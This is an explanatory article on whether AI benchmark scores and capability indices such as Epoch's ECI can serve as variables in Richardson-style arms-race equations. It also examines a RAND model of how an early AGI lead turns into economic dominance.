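# Benchmark scores and capability indices as variables in mathematical models of AI races

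## What race equations require of a measure of capability

An arms race model is a set of equations that describes how the military strength of two rivals changes over time as each responds to the other. The most influential one comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who began to put the causes of war into equations during the First World War. The same kind of model can describe a race in artificial intelligence (AI), with companies or countries as the rivals and the capability of their AI systems in place of military strength. Such a model needs a number for capability, and the usual candidates are scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and indices that combine many such scores. Whether those numbers are good enough depends on how they are used in the equations.

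### The Richardson equations

Richardson's model has two variables, x and y, which stand for the arms levels of two sides, and two equations for how fast each level changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The rate of change of x is dx/dt, measured for example in weapons per year. The term ky makes a side arm faster the more arms its rival has, the term −ax slows it down the more it already has, and g is a constant push that does not depend on either side's arms. The second equation has the same form for the other side. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, called k and l "defence coefficients". The coefficients a and b measure objection to the cost of rearming, while g and h represent feelings about the treaty situation and can be negative if a side is content. Richardson also warned that treating large groups of people this way is a caricature.

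Arms levels stop changing where both right-hand sides equal zero. As long as ab and kl differ, there is exactly one such point:

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

The sign of ab − kl determines whether the two sides settle there. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, lecture notes from Florida State University, gives the proof. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from the equilibrium. The constants drop out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Eliminating Y gives an equation for X whose solutions are built from terms of the form e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. This quadratic always has two real roots, whose sum is −(a + b) and whose product is ab − kl. If ab > kl, both roots are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab < kl, one root is positive and almost any disturbance grows exponentially. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis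 of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret ab > kl as the condition that economic self-restraint outweighs mutual fear.

For example, two identical sides might start with no arms and have a = b = 2 per year and g = h = 3, with arms measured in billions of dollars' worth of weapons. If each side reacts mildly, with k = l = 1, then ab = 4 exceeds kl = 1, and the equilibrium is (2·3 + 1·3)/(4 − 1) = 3 for each. If each reacts strongly, with k = l = 3, then kl = 9 exceeds ab = 4, and the formula gives an equilibrium of −3, which is impossible for a stock of weapons. Because the sides are identical, x and y stay equal, so the equations reduce to dx/dt = 3 − x in the mild case and dx/dt = 3 + x in the strong one.

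| Years elapsed | Arms of each side, k = l = 1 | Arms of each side, k = l = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 57.3 |

Both pairs start out arming at 3 billion a year. After three years, one pair has almost stopped arming and the other is nearly twenty times as heavily armed.

Slow reactions can also make a stable pair unstable. Faria and Martynyuk delay every response by a fixed time to represent intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and factory construction, and they derive the delay beyond which the equilibrium becomes unstable. For the mild case above, this limit is π/6 of a year, a little over six months. With a longer delay, the two sides overshoot, correct too late and swing ever more widely around 3.

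### What Richardson measured

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, from 1909 to 1913. The alliances were of similar size, so he assumed k = l and a = b, which allowed him to add the two equations. The combined budget should then grow at a rate that is a linear function of its size. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* gives the four countries' total spending as £199.2 million in 1909 and £289.0 million in 1913, with yearly increases of 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3 million. Plotted against the average total for each pair of consecutive years, those increases lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. The slope estimates k − a. Since it is positive, kl exceeds ab, and the model implies a runaway race.

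Four points are not much evidence, and the good fit does not show that the alliances were reacting to each other. As Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, exponential growth can just as well come from inside each country, for example through a military-industrial complex. But the test does show that the data had to let Richardson add the budgets of four countries, subtract one year's total from the next, and compare an increase at £200 million with an increase at £260 million. He could do this because, setting inflation aside, a pound is the same amount of money at any level of spending.

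Richardson was less settled on what x stood for. In 1935 he described it as preparedness for war, but in *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938) he changed this to "threats minus co-operation", because trade, travel and correspondence went on alongside the threats. In practice he subtracted a constant for trade from the defence budget, so a negative x means that the side cooperates more than it threatens. *The Richardson theory of 'arms races'* (2009) identifies the first difficulty as deciding what the theory refers to, since Richardson seems to begin with stocks of armaments and the rate at which states add to them. A budget, however, is a flow of money per year. If x is a stock, dx/dt is the rate of buying weapons, but if x is a budget, dx/dt is the rate at which the budget grows.

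Later modellers tried other measures. Smith lists warships, warheads, missile accuracy, and even feelings of hostility. The choice matters because estimates of Richardson equations are sensitive to the measure of military spending and even to the exchange rate used to compare two countries' budgets. Smith reports that most surveys of this literature find limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but then that relationship seemed to break down too. Because every test depends on both the model and the measure, a failed test does not show which was at fault. Anyone who puts AI capability into the equations faces the same problem, with a much newer measure than military budgets.

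### What the equations do with a number

In engineering terms, x and y are state variables, meaning that their values describe the system at a given moment and the equations specify their rates of change. *Some useful definitions*, a handout from MIT's mechanical engineering department, requires a set of state variables to be minimal, complete and independent. Given their current values and any outside inputs, the equations determine everything that follows. The handout separately defines output variables, which can be calculated from the state and the inputs. The amount of fuel in a tank is a state variable, and the position of the gauge's needle is an output. It is worth asking whether any given AI test score is more like a state variable or an output.

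The Richardson equations put a state variable through several operations, and each one assumes something about the numbers.

- **Differentiation.** To get dx/dt one subtracts the level now from the level a little later and divides by the time between. The result has a constant meaning only if a rise from 10 to 11 is the same amount as a rise from 50 to 51.
- **Multiplication by a constant.** The term ax makes the drag on a side proportional to its level, so twice the level brings twice the drag. That presupposes a zero to count from, although g and h can absorb a misplaced one.
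- **Subtraction.** The equation takes ax away from ky, so both products must come out in the same unit, the unit of x per year.
- **Comparison across rivals.** If the sides hold different things, such as the castles and siege trains that Smith mentions, k can serve as a kind of exchange rate between them. If the model contains the gap y − x itself, both sides need a common scale.

Richardson considered a version driven by the gap, with a term K(y − x) in place of ky. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that this version is always stable, and Richardson judged it inadequate for that reason, since arms races do occur. Yet most people have the gap in mind when they ask who is ahead in AI and by how much.

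### Numbers that rank and numbers that measure

These operations don't give meaningful results for every measure. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the standard classification of scales, which sorts them by how far the numbers can be changed without losing the information they record. Apart from scales whose numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts, there are three types.

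| Scale | Changes that keep its meaning | Everyday example | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that preserves the order | Placings in a race | Anna finished ahead of Ben |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Degrees Celsius | Today's rise in temperature equals yesterday's |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Kilograms | This sack weighs twice as much as that one |

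Race placings of 1, 2 and 3 record the same result if someone relabels them 1, 4 and 9. The gaps between the numbers change, but they never showed how far apart the runners were. Relabelling that keeps the order but may stretch or shrink the gaps is called a monotone transformation. Temperature readings do carry information about gaps. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since 68 is not twice 50. Weight has a true zero, so the ratio of two weights is the same in kilograms and in pounds.

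The Richardson equations require a cardinal quantity, meaning one on at least an interval scale, because a rate of change is a difference divided by a time, and an ordinal scale has no meaningful differences. By Stevens's test, a scale is not even an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values. A list of AI models that exists only to show which is best would still do so if every (positive) score were squared, but a race equation fitted to the scores would change.

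How strictly to apply these rules is an old dispute. Stevens himself granted that psychologists often get fruitful results by averaging ordinal data. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, recounts the objection that statistical methods make assumptions about how numbers are distributed, not about where they came from. Hand answers that much depends on the purpose. A description that only has to predict can use any number that predicts well, while a model of a mechanism has to respect the relationships among the things it represents. Extrapolating a test score to next year is description. The Richardson equations claim that a side speeds up in proportion to its rival's level, which is a mechanism, so the stricter standard seems right for them.

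Military quantities can mostly be added and compared as ratios, as race equations require. SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) puts military spending in 2025 at $954 billion for the United States and $336 billion for China, so the United States spent about 2.8 times as much. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China has around 620 warheads and notes that even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile. Before the First World War, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two largest combined, a policy that only makes sense if ships can be added.

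Military spending has a well-defined unit, but its link to strength is uncertain. Spending is an input, as Smith observes, and countries differ in how much capability they get for their money. American spending fell by 7.5% in 2025 mainly because the government approved no new military aid for Ukraine, so the fall is weak evidence of any change in American forces. For AI, both the link to strength and the units are uncertain.

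### Benchmarks, indices and the logistic curve

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually from 0 to 100%. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences. Percentages are a ratio scale for correct answers, so a model that scores 80% got twice as many right as one that scores 40%. But it is not necessarily twice as capable, and going from 40% to 50% does not necessarily take the same improvement as going from 85% to 95%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that each benchmark gives only a narrow picture of capability and that individual benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that the leading models soon score too high for the test to separate them.

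A capability index is one number per AI model, computed from its scores on many benchmarks. The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research institute Epoch AI, which draws on 41 benchmarks and gives models more credit for doing well on harder ones. To connect the index with test scores, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. This is the logistic curve, whose standard form is

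σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where x is now any number and has nothing to do with arms. At x = 0 the curve gives 0.50, at x = 2 it gives 0.88, and at x = 4 it gives 0.98. It is symmetric around the middle, so x = −2 gives 0.12. Suppose that x is a model's capability relative to the difficulty of the test and σ(x) its expected score. The step from 0 to 2 then adds 38 percentage points and the equal step from 2 to 4 adds only 10. If the curve is right, the score is an output in the engineers' sense, like the needle on the fuel gauge, and the state variable lies underneath it.

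Epoch presents the ECI as a scale on which a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. This is the defining property of an interval scale, and whether the index has it is an empirical question. The index's zero and unit are conventions, and Epoch calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves". *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a similar number for each model to build a price index for AI services. It reports that the origin and unit of this number are also arbitrary, but that neither affects the price index. A race equation has terms proportional to the capability level itself, so a modeller cannot assume that the choice of origin and unit won't affect its results.

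Epoch set the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by assigning Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. Weapons and budgets come with units, but one ECI point is defined as a twentieth of the gap between these two models' scores. Epoch may revisit these reference scores as new models and benchmarks arrive.

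## Testing which conclusions survive a change of scale

Epoch AI could have set its capability index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 and GPT-5 scored 1. The order of the models and the relative gaps between them would be the same, so a race model built on the index ought to lead to the same conclusions. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes a definition from measurement theory by Roberts, under which a statement is meaningful if replacing each scale in it with any admissible alternative never changes its truth value. Stevens's classification determines which alternatives are admissible for each type of scale. A modeller can apply this test to the Richardson equations by changing the unit of the arms levels, then moving the zero, and finally stretching the scale unevenly, checking at each step which conclusions still hold.

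### Changing the unit

Suppose the first side's arms are counted in a new unit, so that every value x becomes u = px, while the second side's values become v = qy, with p and q positive. Substituting into the equations gives

du/dt = (kp/q)v − au + pg

dv/dt = (lq/p)u − bv + qh

Rescaling multiplies the reaction coefficient k by p/q and l by q/p, so their product is still kl. The coefficients a and b don't change, so the sign of ab − kl stays the same, and so does the conclusion about stability. Changing the unit of time doesn't affect the conclusion either. All four coefficients are rates per unit of time, so going from years to months divides each by 12 and both ab and kl by 144.

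Comparing k with l to see which side reacts more strongly requires a common unit. If k = l = 1, converting the first side's budget from pounds to francs, at 25 francs to the pound, changes k to 25 and l to 0.04. The first side then appears to react 625 times as strongly as the second. A common unit isn't needed to tell whether the race is stable.

### Moving the zero

Now add the same constant c to both variables, so that u = x + c and v = y + c. The first equation becomes

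du/dt = k(v − c) − a(u − c) + g = kv − au + g + (a − k)c

The coefficients k and a don't change, so the conclusion about stability survives again. Only the constant term changes, from g to g + (a − k)c.

With an index like the ECI, this change can be very large. Suppose a − k = 1 per year and g = 5 points per year, a mild grievance in Richardson's terms. If the zero is moved up 130 points, to the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every score falls by 130, so c = −130 and the constant becomes 5 − 130 = −125. The forecasts are identical once converted back, but the side now appears extremely content. The sign of g can therefore be read as grievance or goodwill only if the scale has a true zero.

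Moving the zero points of the two scales can usually remove the constants g and h. Adding c to x and d to y changes g to g + ac − kd and h to h + bd − lc. Choosing c = −x₀ and d = −y₀ puts both zero points at the equilibrium and makes both constants zero. This works whenever ab and kl differ. For example, if arms are measured from −3, so that u = x + 3, then dx/dt = 3 + x becomes du/dt = u.

Richardson shifted the zero point of his own scale when he subtracted cooperation from threats. As *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explains, the line through his pre-war data crosses the horizontal axis, where arms budgets would stop growing, at about £195 million. Richardson took this to be the level of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. Spending in 1909 was slightly higher, and the arms race began.

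But the crossing point combines the value of cooperation, U₀ + V₀, with the grievances, g and h. It equals U₀ + V₀ − (g + h)/(k − a), where k − a is the slope of the line, about 0.73 per year. If cooperation was worth £195 million, the grievances cancel out. If it was worth £240 million, they add up to a push of about £33 million a year towards arming, and if it was worth £150 million, they add up to an equal push away from it. The budgets fit all three cases equally well, so deciding between them would require a separate measure of cooperation in pounds.

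*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* also quotes Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions, g or h, is really defensiveness, k or l. This can't be settled with data on a scale whose zero is arbitrary, because moving the zero transfers part of the reaction terms into the constants g and h. For the same reason, what Richardson called "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction", the state in which x, y, g and h are all zero, has no counterpart on such a scale.

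Falmagne and Narens (1983) use the permitted changes of scale to narrow down which equations could express a law. Their approach tightly restricts the race equations. If the first equation, dx/dt = f(x, y), must keep exactly the same form, coefficients included, whenever both sides' scores switch to the same new unit and zero, then f(px + c, py + c) must equal p·f(x, y). Setting p = 1 and c = −x shows that f can depend only on the gap y − x, and other values of p show that it must be proportional to the gap, though the factor may differ between a side that is behind and one that is ahead. If each side's factor is the same in both cases, the equation becomes dx/dt = K(y − x), with a counterpart for y. Two sides that follow such equations can close the gap between them, but neither advances once they are level. A model in which both sides keep advancing needs constants expressed in the index's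 units, and the modeller has to convert those constants every time Epoch AI recalibrates the index.

### Stretching the scale

A monotone transformation is a much bigger change. Let u = φ(x) and v = φ(y), where φ is smooth and its slope φ′ is positive everywhere. By the chain rule,

du/dt = φ′(x)·(ky − ax + g)

Since φ′ is never zero, u stops changing exactly when x does. The equilibrium is still there, at φ(x₀) and φ(y₀).

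Its stability survives too. Collect the coefficients in the matrix J, with rows (−a, k) and (l, −b). Very close to the equilibrium, a smooth curve is almost straight, so a small deviation in x turns into a deviation in u that is φ′(x₀) times as large, and likewise for y with φ′(y₀). If D is the diagonal matrix of these two slopes, the small deviations on the new scale follow the matrix DJD⁻¹, whose rows are

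(−a, k·φ′(x₀)/φ′(y₀)) and (l·φ′(y₀)/φ′(x₀), −b)

This is the change of units again, with the local slopes in place of p and q. The slopes cancel in the product of the two reaction coefficients, which is still kl, and the roots λ do not change. The slopes would also cancel if the two sides used different transformations. *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 8* (2023), course notes from the University of British Columbia, gives the general theorem that a smooth change of variables matches the trajectories of the old system with those of the new one and keeps their direction in time. According to the notes, the straight-line approximation determines stability only if no root has a real part of zero, which here excludes the borderline case ab = kl.

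Take a = b = 2, k = l = 1, g = 3 and h = 0. The equilibrium is x₀ = 2 and y₀ = 1. In logarithms, with u = ln x and v = ln y, the equations become

du/dt = e^(v−u) − 2 + 3e^(−u)

dv/dt = e^(u−v) − 2

The rescaled equations are no longer linear and look nothing like Richardson's. Near the equilibrium, the reaction coefficients change from 1 and 1 to 1/2 and 2, but their product is still 1 and the roots are still −1 and −3. If every response has a fixed delay, the longest delay at which the equilibrium stays stable is also the same on both scales.

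An equilibrium survives a change of scale only if it lies inside the range that the new scale covers. An equilibrium at −3, for example, has no counterpart on a logarithmic scale, because negative numbers have no logarithm.

Acceleration does not survive. Differentiating u twice gives

d²u/dt² = φ′(x)·d²x/dt² + φ″(x)·(dx/dt)²

The second term depends on the transformation's curvature, and it can outweigh the first. In the earlier example, the two strongly reacting sides each add 14 billion dollars' worth of weapons in the second year and 38 billion in the third, so the race speeds up when measured in dollars. It slows down on a logarithmic scale, because the natural logarithm of each side's stock rises by 1.31 in the second year and 1.09 in the third.

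Any single series that keeps rising can be turned into a straight line by relabeling each level with the date the series reached it. The relabeled series then advances by exactly one year per year. So if the scale is only ordinal, there is no fact about whether one developer's progress is accelerating.

An ordinal scale can't support a law of motion. Suppose dx/dt = f(x, y), where x and y are two rivals' levels, had to keep its exact form under every monotone transformation of the scale. Some transformations leave the current values of x and y unchanged but have a slope of 2 at x. They double the rate of change while both levels stay the same, so f(x, y) must equal twice itself, which means it is zero. This holds for any two unequal levels, so the only law left is one in which unequal rivals' levels never change.

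### One race on three scales

Suppose two AI developers are 10 ECI points apart and each gains 15 points a year, a realistic pace given that Epoch AI finds the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. We can also measure their progress by time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, the time horizon roughly doubled with every 5 points. At that rate, if a score of 130 corresponds to a horizon of one hour, a score of x corresponds to 2^((x − 130)/5) hours. A third measure is the percentage score on an imaginary benchmark that follows the logistic curve σ((x − 145)/5).

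| Years elapsed | Index, follower and leader | Time horizon in hours | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 and 140 (gap 10) | 1 and 4 (gap 3) | 5% and 27% (gap 22) |
| 1 | 145 and 155 (gap 10) | 8 and 32 (gap 24) | 50% and 88% (gap 38) |
| 2 | 160 and 170 (gap 10) | 64 and 256 (gap 192) | 95% and 99% (gap 4) |

The gap is constant on the index, grows eightfold every year in hours, and first widens and then nearly disappears on the benchmark. It grows eightfold in hours because each year's 15-point rise on the index is three doublings. The ratio of the two horizons stays at 4, because a 10-point gap is always two doublings, while the ratio of the index scores is meaningless. If the follower's effort depended on the gap, that effort would stay constant in a model that used the index, grow eightfold each year in one that used hours, and fall almost to zero after the second year in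 one that used the benchmark.

Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate the effect of a policy. They often compare a group that it affected with one that it didn't, and assume that without the policy the average outcomes of both groups would have moved in parallel. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that if this holds for the outcome itself, it generally fails for its logarithm, and the reverse. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) worked out when the trends are parallel on every monotone scale. In essence, the population has to consist of people assigned to the groups by chance and people whose outcomes have the same distribution in both periods. The condition for two AI developers is simpler and even harder to meet. The gap between them stays constant on every monotone scale only if it is zero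 or neither developer's score changes, because otherwise one can always change the gap by stretching the part of the scale that they are entering.

Conclusions about speed-ups survive some changes of scale but not others. Moving the zero leaves slopes unchanged, and changing the unit multiplies every slope by the same factor, so neither affects the ratio of two slopes. Epoch AI can therefore call the absolute slope of its index, the ECI, meaningless and still treat a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others can change the ratio. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration in 2024 of 90% on the ECI but 40% on the time horizon, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of the horizon before testing for acceleration.

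### Why the lag survives

The follower is eight months behind the leader in every column of the table. After one year, the follower has an index score of 145, a horizon of 8 hours and a benchmark score of 50%. The leader reached all three values four months into the year.

In general, the follower's lag behind the leader, measured in time, is the same under any strictly increasing change of scale. Let L(t) be the leader's level at time t and F(t) the follower's. The lag is t − s, where s is the date at which L(s) = F(t). A change of scale applies a strictly increasing function φ, smooth or not, to both levels. Since φ never gives two different levels the same value, φ(L(s)) = φ(F(t)) exactly when L(s) = F(t), so neither s nor the lag changes.

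The proof assumes that the leader's level always rises. If it fell and recovered, the leader would have been at the follower's level on several dates, giving several possible lags. The proof also assumes that the leader was at the follower's level at some point in the period the data cover. Real developers advance in jumps with each new model, so the leader may never have had exactly the follower's score. In that case, one can use the leader's best score so far and take s as the first date on which it was at least F(t). This definition depends only on the order of the scores, so the result still holds.

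Psychologists have applied this idea to memory. Slamecka and McElree taught people verbal material to a higher or a lower standard and tested them up to five days later. The difference in scores between the two groups did not depend on the delay, so Slamecka and McElree concluded that people forget equally fast however well they learned. Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, objected that a nonlinear transformation of the scores can make such a result appear or disappear. He compared two lumps of radioactive material, one of 20 units and one of 10, that decay at the same rate. The difference in weight shrinks every day, but the large lump always reaches a given weight 0.69 days after the small one.

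Loftus therefore measured the horizontal distance between forgetting curves, in days. In an experiment from 1929, one group had practised a list for 150% of the trials needed to master it and another for 200%. The first group remembered 4.65 items after 1.0 day, and the second remembered that many after 2.2 days. The groups were down to 2.05 items after 4.0 and 6.3 days, respectively. The distance grew from 1.2 to 2.3 days, so the people who had practised more forgot more slowly. Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments.

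He also set out what the method depends on, and most of it applies to AI.

- **A single dimension.** The same score has to mean the same state. Loftus doubted this for people who learn by forming images and people who learn by repetition, even if they recall equally many words. Two AI models with the same index score can likewise be good at different things. Changing the mix of benchmarks in an index is not a monotone transformation, since it can reverse the order of two models, and it can change the lag.
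- **Filling in between data points.** Suppose the leader scored 100 a year ago and 110 today, and the follower scores 105 today. A straight line between the leader's two scores puts the lag at six months. If 5 points are a doubling, the leader went from 1 to 4 in the new units and the follower stands at 2, so a straight line there puts it at eight months. The proof covers the leader's actual path, and a guess about the path depends on the scale again.
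- **Slopes that are steep enough.** Where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in the score becomes a large error in time. An error of 2 index points amounts to less than two months if the leader gains 14 points a year, but to four months if it gains 6.

A lag also doesn't measure how much the leader improved in the meantime. An eight-month lag is a gap of 10 index points if the leader gains 15 points a year, and 20 points if it gains 30 a year.

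### Rewriting a model and assuming a new one

All these results concern one race described on different scales. But a modeller usually picks a scale first and then fits a linear equation to the data on that scale. Doing this on two scales produces two different models, which can make different predictions.

Richardson's own data are an example. He fitted his line to the combined budget itself, but military economists often use the logarithm of spending, as Smith notes. If one plots the yearly increase in the logarithm of the combined budget against its average level, the four points again lie close to a straight line, with a slope of 0.63 and a crossing point of about £193 million. Both lines account for more than 99% of the variation and describe a runaway race with almost the same starting point. But continuing the lines from 1913 to 1916 gives a combined budget of about £1.0 billion for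 the first and about £2.8 billion for the second.

The two equations are different laws, since rewriting Richardson's in logarithms would make it nonlinear and leave its forecast at £1.0 billion. Four data points are too few to show which law is right, and Smith warns that researchers have enough freedom in choosing measures and functional forms to keep searching until the results confirm what they already believed.

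With AI, even the conclusion about stability can depend on the choice of scale. For the two developers who each gain 15 index points a year, Richardson's assumption that k = l and a = b makes k − a the slope of total growth against the total level.

- On the index, growth is the same at every level, so k − a = 0 and the race is on the borderline.
- In hours, each side grows in proportion to its level, at a rate of 3 ln 2 or about 2.1 per year. So k − a is about 2.1, a runaway race.
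- On the benchmark, once both sides are close to 100%, each closes the remaining distance at a rate of about 3 per year. So k − a is about −3, a stable race.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about equilibria. The equilibrium at zero hours and the one at 100% on the benchmark arise from the endpoints of their scales, and no finite index score corresponds to either. The theorem guarantees that a stability result still holds when a model is converted to another scale, but modelers must first find a scale on which the assumed law is true.

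The rows on stability and runaway races in the table below assume that someone has done so. A claim marked "ordinal" stays true under every monotone transformation that meets the conditions in the last column.

| Claim about a race | Weakest scale | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A leads B | Ordinal | Same scale for both sides |
| B is eight months behind A | Ordinal | Same scale for both sides; A's level only rises |
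| The gap has doubled | Interval | Same scale for both sides |
| The gap is 10 points | Interval | Same scale for both sides; a stated unit |
| A is four times as capable as B | Ratio | Same scale for both sides |
| A's progress has sped up | Interval | None |
| The equilibrium is stable | Ordinal | Smooth transformation; equilibrium inside the scale; ab ≠ kl |
| Runaway: the sides move away from the equilibrium | Ordinal | Smooth transformation; equilibrium inside the scale; ab ≠ kl |
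| Runaway: growth is exponential | Interval | None |
| A has a grievance (g is positive) | Ratio | True zeros for both sides |

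## What published AI race models use as capability

Most published models of AI races include a variable for capability but don't base it on measurements. The modeller chooses a plausible equation or payoff and derives its consequences without giving capability a unit. The equation still determines what kind of scale capability would have to be measured on.

### The RAND model of two economies

The most detailed recent example comes from the research organisation RAND. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a human can, turns into lasting economic dominance. Two blocs, a leader and a follower, produce a single good with capital, human workers and AI. Output per person in each bloc is

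y = k^α · [X(1 + ηa)]^(1−α)

where k is capital per person, a is the amount of AI labour per person and η is the productivity of AI labour relative to human labour. The exponent α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Capability is X, which Sytsma calls technology quality. It multiplies the output of all labour, human and artificial.

Sytsma then takes natural logarithms and defines the technology gap as

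Δx = ln X_L − ln X_F = ln(X_L/X_F)

The gap is a difference between two logarithms, so it equals the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader's technology is twice as good, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times as good.

This requires a ratio scale for X, because the ratio stays the same if the unit changes but not if the zero moves. If a modeller used ECI scores of 140 and 130 for X, the gap would be ln(140/130) = 0.07. If Epoch AI had placed the zero 120 points higher, the same two models would score 20 and 10, and the gap would be 0.69. Time horizons have a true zero, and horizons of 4 hours and 1 hour give a gap of 1.39. But X also has to multiply output, and an AI that completes tasks four times as long does not necessarily make labour four times as productive. If productivity rose with the square root of the horizon, the gap would be 0.69. The ECI could instead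 stand in for ln X, which needs only an interval scale, but the modeller would then have to find out how much one ECI point adds to ln X.

Three linked equations describe how the leader's advantage changes. Besides Δx they contain the deployment gap Δz, which compares how widely the blocs use AI, and the hardware gap Δh, which compares their capacity to run it. Both are also in logarithms. With some of Sytsma's letters changed for simplicity, the equations are

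dΔx/dt = f₁ + λ₁Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = f₂ + ρΔx + λ₂Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = f₃ + μΔy + λ₃Δh

The constants f₁, f₂ and f₃ represent a temporary head start, which fades after 3 to 24 months. A negative λ means a gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps to build even better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence-explosion dynamic. The coefficient β measures how much a bloc learns from the AI it runs, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. The coefficient τ limits deployment when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows, and μ measures how strongly the income gap Δy feeds into hardware investment.

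When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, the first two equations have the same form as Richardson's, with −λ₁ and −λ₂ in place of a and b, and β and ρ in place of k and l. But Richardson's variables belong to two rivals, whereas Δx and Δz are two parts of one bloc's lead. The equations have no separate term for a follower that tries harder because it is losing, since the λs already include any catching up it does.

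Sytsma distinguishes four cases, depending on whether hardware limits deployment and on how fast investment responds to productivity. The table gives the conditions under which a lead fades.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ | λ₂ < τ, λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same as with fast capital | λ₂ < τ, and technology, hardware and capital are jointly stable |

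With fast capital and plentiful hardware, the income gap is Δx + Δz. Slow capital delays the growth of that gap but does not stabilize an unstable pair of technology and deployment equations. Scarce hardware slows deployment at first, but it also gives the leader another way to become dominant. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI and so improve its technology. The shortage protects the leader if this feedback loop is strong enough.

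### Where the RAND parameters come from

Sytsma sets a range for each coefficient without using benchmark scores. Some ranges have a reasonable historical basis. The range for capital depreciation is 7 to 12% a year, as in national accounts. The range for λ₂ comes from the spread of smartphones, whose adoption rose from 10 to 50% in four years. The range for λ₃ comes from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ corresponds to extra spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3 and 10% of GDP a year.

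Other ranges are closer to guesses. In the model, AI labour is 1 to 16 times as productive as human labour, because a machine can work 168 hours a week instead of 40 and might be up to four times as efficient per hour. Sytsma lets β and ρ vary from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that the two effects they represent have no empirical precedent.

The range for λ₁, from −0.30 to 0.50 per year, matters most. The lower end is based on studies of how fast research loses its value, typically about 15% a year. For the upper end, Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of ln 2/0.5, or about 1.4 a year. Automating AI research might make this progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma takes a factor of four, assumes that half of software progress counts towards X and that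 the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up, and obtains 0.5 × 0.25 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53.

This step mistakenly uses a constant push as the value of λ₁, which multiplies the gap in the equation. The calculation shows how much faster ln X grows in the leading bloc than in the following one, so its result is the same kind of term as f₁. Using it as λ₁ gives the same push only when Δx = 1, a lead of 2.7 to 1. Leaving deployment aside, a constant push of 0.53 with a λ₁ of −0.15 would make the gap level off at Δx = 3.5, a 34-fold lead. With a λ₁ of 0.53, the lead grows without limit.

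### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with 500 for each combination of head start and speed of capital adjustment. Coefficients were drawn uniformly from their ranges. A lead counts as a "decisive economic advantage" if feedback keeps widening it. Sytsma separately counts the runs in which the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's.

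| Head start | Lead fades, fast capital | Lead fades, slow capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

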